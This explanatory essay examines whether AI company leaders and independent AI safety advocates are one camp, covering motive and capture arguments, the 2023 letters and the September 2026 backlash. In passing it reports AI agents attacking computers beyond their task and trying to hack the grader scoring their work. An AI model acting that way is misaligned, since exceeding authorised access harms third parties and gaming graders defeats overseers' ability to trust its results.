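# Are AI Company Leaders and Independent AI Safety Advocates One Camp?

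## The two groups and the charge that joins them

Some leaders of the companies building advanced artificial intelligence warn in public that it could do catastrophic harm. So do campaigners who have no part in those companies and want the work slowed, put under stricter rules, or stopped. Critics often ignore the warning and question the people giving it. They argue that AI companies profit when people think AI is powerful enough to be dangerous, and that the campaigners are either colluding with the companies or advertising for them for free. Critics who make this argument most loosely treat everyone who gives the warning as one interested party.

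The companies are *frontier labs*, which train the most capable general AI models. The ones that come up most are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). A *lab executive* is a person who leads a frontier lab and usually owns part of it. Sam Altman is chief executive of OpenAI. Dario Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which went public in autumn 2026 at $83 a share, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind and ran it for years. In August 2026, Pichai and Hassabis told staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Koray Kavukcuoglu would take over the daily running of the lab. Hassabis now chairs the lab and is chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, so he still counts as a lab executive.

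An *independent advocate* is a person or group that campaigns on AI risk without working for a frontier lab or owning part of one. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, is a typical example. In early 2023 it published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in advanced AI research. The Decoder reported that it later published a statement on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), whose signers included Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Prince Harry.

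Some advocates are *pause activists*, who want governments to stop the training of more capable AI, by law or treaty, until someone shows that it is safe. They include the campaign group PauseAI and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s. Many advocates also ask for more modest measures. Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning (the technique behind current AI), signed the 2023 pause letter, but he also asked for a register of companies that work on tools like ChatGPT, according to Fortune (2023). That autumn, he and fellow pioneer Geoffrey Hinton joined 22 other experts in proposing that companies and governments spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety, according to VentureBeat.

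*Existential risk* is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. In the most debated version, developers build AI systems more capable than themselves, the systems pursue aims nobody intended, and people notice too late to correct them or switch them off. In the blog essay *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) cites a survey that asked AI researchers about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

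"Catastrophic" also includes disasters that humanity would survive. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes an incident earlier in the year in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computers nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the grader that scored their work. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked machines, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

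### Who stands where

The people in this dispute can be sorted fairly well by whether they run or own part of an AI company and whether they say AI could be catastrophic.

| | Says AI could be catastrophic | Thinks such fears are wrong or overblown |
|---|---|---|
| **Runs or owns part of an AI company** | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind and Alphabet) | Yann LeCun (AMI Labs), Jensen Huang (Nvidia) |
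| **Does neither** | Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Eliezer Yudkowsky, PauseAI | Emily Bender, Melanie Mitchell |

The executives on the left have all warned publicly about AI's dangers. *Behind the Curtain* (Axios, 2026) reports that Amodei warned in January 2026 of civilisation-level damage. *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Altman spoke in September of two ways AI progress "could go very badly". Hassabis and Altman both signed the one-sentence statement of May 2023 that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, as did Hinton and Bengio.

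The table's right column includes LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio. He was Meta's chief AI scientist before founding AMI Labs, which he now chairs and which Alexander calls a $3 billion company. He has "zero concerns" about human extinction and thinks Amodei "deluded", according to Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips that AI models train on, told *The New Yorker* in 2023 that he had never worried about the technology. (Nvidia is not a frontier lab in the sense above, but the table's top row deliberately covers more than frontier labs, because a chip seller has at least as large a stake in AI as a lab does.) Bender, a linguist, criticises talk of AI doom as harshly as AI marketing. Mitchell, a computer scientist, argued alongside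 LeCun and against Bengio in a 2023 public debate in Toronto on whether AI is an existential threat.

"Does neither" describes Hinton's and Bengio's present positions. Hinton worked at Google until May 2023, when he quit to speak freely about the risks of AI. Bengio used to advise Microsoft and has collaborated with IBM. Alexander's statement that neither man was affiliated with a major AI company is true of Hinton only from his resignation onwards.

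Famous names also give a poor idea of how many people are in each box. The 2024 survey that Alexander cites covered 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. Over half put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 10% or more, so the bottom-left box holds many people who aren't well known. The bottom-right box probably does too, since the remaining researchers gave lower numbers, though someone who says 5% isn't really denying the risk.

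News coverage tends to group people by column, according to their beliefs about AI risk. Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* (2026), a who's who of the fight over AI risk, divides people this way ("doomer" is slang for someone who expects AI to end in disaster). By that test, Amodei and Yudkowsky are in the same camp, whereas grouping by row puts Amodei with LeCun and Huang.

Amodei clearly doesn't want to be grouped with Yudkowsky. In a January 2026 essay quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), he complained that the "doomerism" of 2023 and 2024 used language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction", though he insisted that the real danger had come closer since. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He asks instead for *pacing*, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities by agreement or rule without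 stopping it. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took a similar line in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's second essay. They want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but they also think it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Pause activists would probably reject both positions.

The labs' *safety staff* fit neither group well. Their job is to find out what models might do wrong and prevent it. They draw a salary from the lab and may hold its shares, but some took the job because they were frightened of AI. Amodei was once one of them. In 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he told an interviewer that the safety team so far consisted of himself and Paul Christiano.

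Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found a nonprofit, and later put the chance of doom soon after human-level AI at 50/50. Alexander counts dozens of former employees who now warn publicly about AI. Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to disparage the company, though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, probably giving up millions, and accused the company of "gambling with our lives". Former employees who campaign like this count as independent advocates only if they keep no shares or other stake, however fiercely they criticize the company.

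Outside evaluators are even harder to place in either group. METR, the best known, is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Amodei wants such evaluators to have desks and employee-like access at every frontier lab, so that they can check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that anyone in that position stays independent for long, and quotes another critic, SE Gyges, who says Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. If that is right, an evaluator's independence depends on the goodwill of the company it inspects, though this doesn't mean METR's findings are wrong.

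### Three claims inside one charge

A *motive-based critique* answers a warning by pointing to what the speaker gains from it. LeCun made one in an interview quoted by Capacity, when he said "Don't listen to CEOs", because they have "a vested interest in propping up the power of the products they sell". He also argued that AI tools are still poor at reasoning, which someone can check without knowing who sells them.

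People sometimes confuse this critique with a charge of hypocrisy. When Altman called for limits on superintelligence at the end of November 2026, Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, sarcastically wished that someone could do something about it. That is a fair jab at Altman, who runs a frontier lab, but it doesn't apply to Hinton or PauseAI, who have no lab to slow down.

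The motive-based critique is also hard to apply to independent advocates. It rests on a salary, a shareholding or a product at a frontier lab, and independent advocates have none of these. A critic therefore needs a further claim that connects the advocate to the executive. People make three such claims and switch between them, often within a paragraph.

The *claim of shared motive* is that executives and advocates warn about AI for the same self-interested reasons. Alexander sets out the usual explanations. Saying that AI could kill everyone makes it sound powerful enough for businesses to want to buy it. News coverage of extinction takes space from plagiarism and water use. Frightened governments might also trust only a few big companies with AI and ban everyone else. This last explanation is an example of *regulatory capture*, in which an industry bends regulation to its own benefit, often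 against smaller rivals. All of these are motives for a company. Someone who attributes them to a PauseAI volunteer has to say what the volunteer would gain, and support that with evidence about individuals, such as what they earn and own, what they said before they had anything to sell, and whether their message changes when their interests do.

The *claim of shared backing* is that the same money and institutions support both groups. A critic can make it without calling anyone a liar. Karpf makes a limited version of it about evaluators. He argues that AI safety is a very small world, and that if evaluators were paid as much as lab staff, the money would come from "the very same funders who are deeply invested in Anthropic". If they were paid less, he expects they would end up applying to Anthropic for jobs. The claim can be tested against grant records, share registers and career histories,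 and it could be true of some organisations but not others.

One document in Alexander's essay bears on both of these claims, in opposite directions. It is a 62-page record of a debate on 27 October 2013 in which Amodei, who did not then work in tech, discussed the risk from superintelligence with Yudkowsky and others. It shows, as Alexander argues, that Amodei was worried before Anthropic or OpenAI existed and could profit from the worry. It also shows a future lab executive and a future pause activist discussing strategy in the same small circle. People who argue that the two groups share backing could cite this, but a common origin is not the same as common funding.

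The *claim of shared effect* is that warnings from both groups help the same companies, regardless of the speakers' beliefs, intentions or finances, for instance by pushing governments towards rules that only a rich company can afford to follow. Whether this is true depends on which laws pass after the warnings, who lobbied for them, and who benefits as a result.

It is quite possible to believe in the shared effect and not in the shared motive. In October 2023 Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who had co-founded the research team Google Brain, told an Australian newspaper that big technology companies were "lying" about some of AI's risks in order to shut down competition. LeCun, then still at Meta, would not go that far. "Lying is a big word that I haven't used," he wrote, in a post that VentureBeat reproduced; some technology leaders were "genuinely worried", and wrong. Yet in the same period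 LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of "massive corporate lobbying" and attempted regulatory capture, as Tangermann, in *Godfather of AI Warns That Powerful Companies Are Seizing Control of It*, recounts. Hinton and Bengio came into the same post in a different role. They were "giving ammunition", in the wording that DailyAI preserves, to people who were lobbying for a ban on open AI research, the kind whose results anyone may use and build on. LeCun did not suggest that either of them stood to gain anything. (Meta, which gave its models away, did stand to lose from such a ban.)

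LeCun has since become more critical of Amodei. In November 2026 he wrote that Amodei had always been "hyping the dangers so that open models would be made illegal", in a post quoted in *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud* (Faisal, 2026). This accusation concerns one executive's motive and doesn't change LeCun's 2023 position on Hinton and Bengio.

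Karpf's view of Amodei is closer to LeCun's in 2023. He thinks Amodei has a conscience and believes what he says. But he also thinks that Amodei's proposals all happen to benefit Anthropic, and that Amodei would revise them if they hindered the company. He therefore doesn't consider sincerity a safeguard, and wants the government to regulate the labs however good their leaders' intentions are.

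## How the two groups came to be treated as one

In the early 2010s very few people seriously worried that AI might escape human control, and many of them knew each other. Yudkowsky worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small Californian nonprofit that studied how to make a superintelligent AI safe. Some people around MIRI belonged to *effective altruism*, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) traces the movement to 2009, when two Oxford philosophers started a pledge to give at least 10% of one's income to the most effective charities. Many effective altruists later made the danger from AI their cause.

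### Worried before they had companies

Amodei's debate with Yudkowsky in October 2013 came out of this circle. MIRI (2014) describes Amodei, then a postdoc in biophysics at Stanford, as one of three guests from "the effective altruism community". The others were Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student, and Holden Karnofsky, who co-ran the charity evaluator GiveWell.

According to MIRI's transcript, Karnofsky opened by saying that he and the other guests, Amodei and Steinhardt, often complained to each other that MIRI's strategy was bad. Yudkowsky worried about an AI that aims at smiling faces instead of human happiness and so fills the universe with them. Amodei and Steinhardt found that kind of failure implausible. Yudkowsky also wanted safety built into an AI's overall design from the start. Amodei doubted that a system would necessarily be dangerous because it contained parts nobody fully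 understood, such as the artificial vision he expected Google to build within 10 or 20 years. Yudkowsky and Amodei both took the problem seriously, but they already disagreed about how hard it was.

Altman's worries also predate his company. In February 2015, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". That May he emailed Elon Musk, who had been saying similar things in public. Altman thought nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. They and several others founded OpenAI that December as a nonprofit that promised to put humanity's benefit ahead of financial return. Altman later wrote that Yudkowsky had been "critical in the decision to start openai".

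Amodei moved into AI in 2014 and, according to his November 2026 essay, was working on its risks by 2016. In 2017, while at OpenAI, he told an interviewer that he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety, and hoped that they could learn to cooperate. He also hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, as OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. Alexander quotes a *New Yorker* account of a presentation in which Hedley suggested a coalition of AI labs that would eventually coordinate with an international body similar to NATO. Hedley recalled that Brockman kept asking how this would help OpenAI raise money and win. Amodei's 2026 call for coordinated pacing recognisably descends from this idea, which is older than Anthropic.

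Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and started Anthropic in 2021. The company has since presented itself as more safety-minded than the other leading labs, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

Both companies therefore began by arguing that AI might be catastrophic, as an independent advocate could have done. They then argued that careful people had better build it before careless people do, which pause activists reject. Someone who hears only the first argument could easily take the companies and the campaigners for allies. Many effective altruists also went to work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so the labs and the campaign groups shared friends and former colleagues. The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 added to the suspicion that the two groups were one camp, because its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was effective altruism's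 most famous donor and a large investor in Anthropic.

### 2023: shared letters and an open accusation

Most of the public first heard of the two groups in 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. On 22 March, the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for a pause in training any model more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest.

Musk's signature got most of the attention. He had left OpenAI's board in 2018, and earlier that March he had registered a new AI company, xAI. A six-month halt at the leading labs would have given him time to catch up. Whatever his reasons for signing, critics could now point to a campaigners' letter signed by a businessman who stood to benefit from it.

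The heads of the three leading labs did not sign. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that slowing down "made little sense" in 2023, because the models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compared studying their safety to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Yudkowsky also refused to sign, but because he thought the letter asked for too little. He wrote in *Time* that the halt should be worldwide and have no end date.

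On 16 May Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, the best-known AI company, testified before a Senate subcommittee. He said that if the technology went wrong, "it can go quite wrong", and proposed a federal agency to license the most capable models. Gary Marcus, an academic who had criticised OpenAI for years, testified beside him and also wanted a new agency. Many people probably began to suspect then that talk of danger was a lobbying tactic.

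Two weeks later the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published the one-sentence statement that preventing extinction from AI should be a priority. Amodei, Altman, Hassabis, Hinton and Bengio all signed it. The statement doesn't ask for a pause, a licence or any other specific measure, which is presumably why both people who wanted a pause and people who were training the next model could sign it. But a reader who saw only the names would have seen chief executives on the same side as the people who wanted to restrain them.

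Ng made the accusation openly in the *Australian Financial Review* at the end of October. He thought some big technology companies didn't want to compete with open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify, and so "they're creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". He said lobbyists had used this fear to argue for laws that would badly damage open-source developers.

Ng didn't name anybody, but Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023) listed Musk, Altman, Hassabis, Hinton and Bengio as people who had pushed the claim that AI could cause human extinction. The first three owned or ran AI companies. Hinton had left Google that spring, and Bengio was a university professor. An accusation about companies now covered two academics only because they held the same belief.

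Hinton called Ng's claim a conspiracy theory and replied, "I left Google so that I could speak freely about the existential threat." This is a good answer to a charge of corporate motive, because someone who wanted to help Google by exaggerating the danger had no obvious need to resign first.

LeCun's reply to Hinton got around the objection by falling back on the claim of shared effect. He wrote that Hinton and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" people who wanted to lock up AI research and protect their own businesses. If the help is inadvertent, Hinton's resignation, his honesty and his bank account are all beside the point. (In a post that VentureBeat reproduced, LeCun also praised Meta, then his employer, as a big technology company that wasn't lying about existential risk.)

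Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging app Signal, connected the two groups in a third way. She called the belief in existential risk a "quasi-religious ideology" without scientific support, and said that big technology companies were using it to promote their products and strengthen their position. Ng and LeCun mainly feared for open-source AI, whereas Whittaker and critics like her think that talk of extinction distracts from harms such as copyright theft and lost jobs. By November 2023, people with quite different complaints about the AI industry had each connected the campaigners to it.

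### The charge reaches the White House

For the next two years this argument was mostly among researchers, campaigners and companies. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI and crypto czar, joined in. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had published an essay arguing that some fear of AI was appropriate. Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said the company was principally responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups.

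Sacks accused Anthropic in his post and didn't mention independent advocates, who had done much of the work on the state laws he was complaining about. California had passed one of those laws, SB 53, a few weeks earlier. The campaign group Encode had co-sponsored it, and Anthropic had endorsed it. Sacks's claim that Anthropic was behind the wave of state laws implied that groups like Encode were either its instruments or irrelevant. Encode and Anthropic did both want SB 53, but that doesn't mean Encode was working for Anthropic.

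Amodei's complaint about the "doomerism" of 2023 and 2024 appeared three months later, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He also wrote that the people he meant had called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them, and that a backlash had been inevitable even then. A much larger backlash came eight months later, and his company was among its main targets.

### September 2026

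On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in a seven-post thread on X. He had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He expected readers to suspect publicity, so he wrote "This is not a marketing stunt" and added that many executives and senior researchers toned down their language for the press and admitted their fear in private. He thought Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but believed they had to get there first because nobody else would behave responsibly. Altman had said much the same about Google in 2015. Coxon thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models.

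Fortune reported that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that they had 169 million views five days after the resignation, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI had drawn. *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (Lambert, 2026) gives a plausible explanation. People had been giving similar warnings for years, but by 2026 outsiders were ready to listen because they had watched AI agents attack the company Hugging Face and AI solve a famous problem in mathematics. Lambert also thought that Coxon had no idea the posts would get such a response.

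Then people who still worked at Anthropic publicly agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger leads the company's alignment science, which is research on making AI do what people intend. He replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote. Amodei said, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

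This made the two groups even harder to tell apart. Coxon went from lab employee on Monday to critic of the labs by Tuesday night, and Amodei, the chief executive he was accusing, said he was mostly right. The blogger paddo took this to mean that the two men had never disagreed about the facts, only about what to do, since Amodei later published a plan under which Anthropic would keep building. But someone who already thought the warnings were a performance could point out that the whistleblower and his target were saying much the same thing.

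That reading appeared within three days. Ough (2026) collected some of the first examples in *Welcome to the AI doom wars*. Parker Thayer, a researcher, called the thread the start of a "well-funded PR operation" to help Democrats "regulate AI into oblivion". Musk, who by then owned a frontier lab himself, replied that "the groundwork for this psy op" had been laid for a long time. Thayer had noticed that well-known "AI doomers" shared Coxon's posts in the first minutes, and he argued that they and the AI companies belonged to the same funding networks. The networks exist, but for Thayer's story to be true, investors in Anthropic would have to be paying for a campaign to destroy the industry they had invested in.

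Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* that weekend. In it he acknowledged that Anthropic's earlier work on risk had already brought accusations of hype, doomerism and regulatory capture. Karpf reported that Altman responded favourably, and that Musk did too, only days after posting about a psy op. Karpf also pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow.

The essay probably did more to make people treat the two groups as one than anything since the statement of May 2023. That statement had committed its signers to very little, but now the heads of rival companies were backing a slowdown, in the same week that Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Sanders wanted something very different from Amodei, but he used the companies' own words, saying that "the very people building this technology" admitted that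 it could threaten humanity.

On 14 September, President Trump posted that fears of AI "taking over the World" were "a HOAX" (quoted in Johnston, 2026, *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*). Around the same time, a Pentagon account posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and the White House reposted it. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, called the movement's ideology "dangerous".

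Effective altruism was a convenient target because the name covers people in both groups, including some lab researchers, donors and campaigners. Officials who attack it don't have to say whom they are accusing of what. The movement is also easy for people on the right to dislike, since 70% of its members leaned left in a 2024 survey that Forlini cites. In her account, opponents of regulation were using culture-war language to discredit public worry about AI before it could turn into law. If so, it hadn't worked yet. A *Politico* poll she cites found that 63% of Americans, most of whom have never been effective altruists, saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity.

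Other critics targeted particular people and organisations, and they gave two different accounts. In one, the companies were using the campaigners. Hashim's *Innovation Council's directors include execs at David Sacks' VC firm* (2026) reports that Sacks, no longer AI czar but still a presidential adviser, opposed the companies' call for a coordinated slowdown and again warned of "regulatory capture". Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) gave the other account, describing AI safety experts as a partisan class who used "industry allies" and media pressure to install themselves as overseers of AI. It called METR "Anthropic's favored" evaluator and compared the experts to the people who had policed disinformation on social media.

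The other story was that the campaigners had got inside the companies. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel at first took Coxon's resignation at face value. He later argued in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026) that Coxon had belonged to an organised ideological group before he worked at any lab, and that the group had planned the publicity. Goertzel granted that Coxon's fear seemed heartfelt.

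Pirate Wires' *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar* (2026) cited unnamed sources who said that DEY., a public relations firm with many prominent AI safety clients, was booking Coxon's interviews. Coxon had said that he wasn't working with any outside organisation, so if the sources are right, he misled people about the help he was getting. But the firm represents safety advocates, so the allegation doesn't connect him to Anthropic's interests. If anything, it supports Goertzel's account over the one in which the company planned the whole thing.

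These stories are hard to combine, since in one the company secretly benefits from the campaign and in the other the campaign has infiltrated the company. Yet both put Coxon, Amodei, METR and the donors on one side, and a person scrolling past a dozen such posts a day would mostly remember that. Some journalists tried to separate the factions again. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026), a guide for the American broadcaster NPR, presented the dispute as a range of competing voices and ideologies, and explicitly not as a clash between two sides.

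### Who was behind the backlash?

Tyler Johnston tried to find out who was spreading these accusations. He used keyword searches and AI tools to collect over 10,000 posts from X and identify dozens of accounts promoting the case against AI safety advocates. He then sorted the posts into nine lines of attack and plotted how often each appeared per day. These included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", tying AI safety to the "woke left", attacking METR, and arguing that existing liability law makes new AI regulation unnecessary.

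All nine had been around for a while, and Johnston found that each spiked right after Coxon's resignation. He thinks Amodei's essay explains the sudden interest in METR, because Amodei had proposed putting evaluators like METR inside the labs.

Much of the posting and boosting came from an overlapping set of accounts with ties to the White House, the AI industry or political operatives. Johnston names the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the *All-In* podcast and three political groups that oppose AI regulation: Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action and Alliance for the Future. He also found heavy posting by commentators with no known industry ties, such as Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, and by a few people on the left who dismiss safety fears as industry hype. He concludes that the backlash was itself a concerted messaging campaign, so the accusation "fits the accusers just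 as much."

The study is good evidence that people with a stake in unregulated AI were prominent in the backlash, but much weaker evidence that they organised it. Johnston searched for accounts promoting this particular narrative, so his sample can't show what share of all the criticism came from industry. The spike after 8 September is also weak evidence of coordination. Coxon was being widely discussed that week, so people who dislike AI safety advocates would have posted more with or without instructions. Showing coordination would require more, such as payments, shared drafts, or the same unusual wording appearing on many accounts within an hour or so.

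Johnston also has a stake in this dispute. He is executive director of the Midas Project, according to the Future of Life Institute, which interviewed him about using the watchdog tactics of animal rights campaigners on AI companies. Hashim calls the Midas Project an AI advocacy group, and Model Republic, the site that published the study, links to the group's social media accounts. Johnston is therefore one of the people the backlash was aimed at. He does say that many well-funded groups are trying to spread the message about AI risk, and that any powerful interest group deserves scepticism. OpenAI has also subpoenaed his organisation, which fits badly with the idea of a single camp.

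Hashim found in November that two of Innovation Council Action's three directors were senior executives at Craft Ventures, the investment firm that Sacks founded. Craft replied that it was neither a donor to the group nor involved in it, and that employees may sit on nonprofit boards in a personal capacity. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Leading the Future started in 2025 with more than $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. So Brockman had helped to fund one of the groups in Johnston's network, while Altman, who runs the same company, was endorsing Amodei's call to slow down. Brockman's funding of the other side counts against the view that OpenAI was behind the warnings.

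The best evidence of payment so far covers a longer period than September. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* reported in November that more than 80 influencers had probably been paid, over more than a year, to share articles that mostly favoured the AI industry, including attacks on "AI doomers". Most of the posts showed no sign of sponsorship. One disclosed that it was an advertisement and named Build American AI, a group connected to Brockman and to the founders of Andreessen Horowitz.

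## The charge that warnings help leading companies shut out rivals

Many of the critics who attacked the labs in September 2026 argued that leading AI companies frighten governments into passing rules that a rich company can live with and a small one can't. This is the most serious version of the claim of shared effect. Ng and LeCun had made similar accusations in 2023. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recounts that Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush their future competitors.

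### How a rule can help the company it restrains

The economist George Stigler popularized the theory of regulatory capture. The Daily Economy's *Rethinking Regulatory Capture* attributes capture partly to companies' concentrated interest in the rules. A few companies may gain a lot of money from one clause, so they follow every draft, while each member of the public loses too little to do the same.

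The conservative commentator Erick Erickson uses the airlines as an example in *Against AI regulatory capture* (The Alpena News, 2026). For 40 years the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines, known as trunk carriers, could fly the main routes between American cities. It never approved a new one, while the existing carriers kept flying.

A regulator can have a similar effect without refusing anyone, by imposing the same cost on every company. To use invented figures, suppose a new law makes every AI developer spend $20 million a year on audits, lawyers and security staff. That is 0.04% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year, but 40% for one that takes in $50 million. The smaller company has to raise its prices, find investors to cover the bill, or give up. Investors can work this out in advance, so some startups never get funded.

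The large company now has fewer rivals. If that lets it charge even 0.1% more, it earns an extra $50 million a year, which is two and a half times what the law costs it. Its managers could sincerely complain about the paperwork even if the law raised the company's profits.

Executives know this. In 2018, when Congress was considering rules for social media, Facebook's founder Mark Zuckerberg said that "a larger company like ours inherently just has the resources" to follow more rules, while a smaller company might find it harder. The libertarian magazine Reason quoted him in a June 2026 article about self-serving AI regulation. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner was blunter, giving Anthropic's supposed mantra as "If you can't beat your competitors, regulate them."

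Erickson's best evidence comes from Amodei's September essay. Amodei wants Congress to require transparency and third-party audits, but he doesn't mention product liability, which would make a company pay for harm its products cause. Audits are a fixed cost that burdens small firms most, while liability grows with what a product does and would fall hardest on a company like Anthropic. Erickson thinks a company that only wanted safety would have asked for liability too.

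The economics here is sound, but the argument depends on small companies having to pay. If the law in the example exempted every company with revenue under $500 million, the startup would pay nothing and the law would slightly handicap the large company. Amodei says that Anthropic aims for something like this. In August 2026, he responded to Sacks's accusation that he wanted a "DMV for AI" by saying that the company tries very hard to make proposals that "disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies" (Fortune, 2026). He also said that whether regulation leads to capture "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of". Amodei has an interest in saying this, but anyone can check it by reading who has to comply with each bill.

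Erickson's answer to exemptions is that he expects an approval process based on model size, which Anthropic would get through and startups would not. That could well hurt a startup trying to reach the frontier, since it would need approval before it had much revenue. But a startup training a model that large is probably already spending hundreds of millions of dollars on computing, so an extra $20 million would be annoying but unlikely to stop it.

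People also disagree about how large the cost would be. In a comment thread on the newsletter Strange Loop Canon, Alexander repeated his estimate that safety testing might add a thousandth to total costs. People at AI labs had told him that most of the cost would come from things like complexity and personnel. A critic objected that even an overhead of 1–2% assumes that a company can keep safety work separate from its other work. In practice, the critic argued, people have to wait for each other, which slows product development across the whole organisation.

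If the critic is right, rules cost more than Alexander thinks, but it's less clear that they favour the leaders. A delay isn't a fixed cost. The policy analyst Dean Ball, in a passage that Willison (2026) reproduced, explained that labs earn back much of the cost of a frontier model in the few months after its release, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink. Every week of delay uses up some of that time. If the profitable period were 26 weeks, a four-week wait for approval would take about 15% of it, which is far more painful than 0.04% of revenue. (A startup with a single product and little cash might still suffer more.)

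### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1983 the American economist Bruce Yandle explained how idealists and profiteers can support the same law. His example was the ban on Sunday alcohol sales in parts of the United States. Baptists supported the ban because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, liked it because it closed their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the ban, and the bootleggers could quietly help the same politicians without ever meeting the Baptists.

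Bootleggers also have a reason to care about the details of a law, which the Baptists may not read closely. Economists often illustrate this with the American Clean Air Act. After Congress amended it in 1977, regulators made all new coal power plants install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke, even if the plants burned low-sulphur coal. Environmentalists wanted cleaner air. Eastern mining interests, whose coal was high in sulphur, wanted to stop power plants from switching to cleaner coal from the West. The environmentalists got their law, but it made cleaning the air more expensive than necessary.

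Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, applied Yandle's theory to AI in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, published three weeks after Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency. In his version, the Baptists are people who believe AI threatens humanity. He thought they were wrong but wrote that "they really mean it". The bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if the government approved a few AI vendors and protected them from startups and open-source competition.

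Andreessen argued that the bootleggers usually win. After the financial crisis of 2008, reformers wanted to deal with banks that were "too big to fail". Congress passed a long and complicated law, and the biggest banks went on to become even bigger. (Andreessen's firm invests in the startups that such rules would hurt, so he had a stake in the argument too.)

If this theory is right, it's a reason to reject the claim of shared motive, because it requires two groups, the Baptists and the bootleggers, who want the same law for different reasons. Someone who uses the theory against PauseAI therefore grants that its volunteers mean what they say, and claims only that the companies will benefit from their work. The think tank R Street makes this distinction. It describes a diverse community of safety advocates who want government intervention, then warns that industry might steer the resulting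 rules to its own advantage.

Andreessen added that some apparent Baptists were probably bootleggers too, namely those who take a salary or grants to spread panic about AI. But their interest differs from that of Yandle's bootleggers, who profit from the law itself. A campaigner at a nonprofit gets paid because donors are worried, whether or not any law passes, and might lose their job if a ban succeeded and the donors stopped worrying. That can still bias someone towards alarm, but it doesn't give them Altman's reasons for wanting a licensing agency.

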